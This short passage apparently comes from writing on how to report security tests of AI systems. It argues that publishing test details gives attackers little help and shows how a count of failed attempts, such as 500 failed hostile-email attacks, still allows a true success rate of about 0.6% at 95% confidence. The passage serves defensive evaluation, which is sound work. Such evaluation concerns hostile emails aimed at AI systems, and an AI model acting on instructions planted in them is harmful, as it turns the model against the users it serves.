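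All this would fit on a page or two and give an attacker little help. Readers can use the number of attempts to work out how often an attack could still succeed despite a clean result. If the email attack failed 500 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one hostile email in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level.
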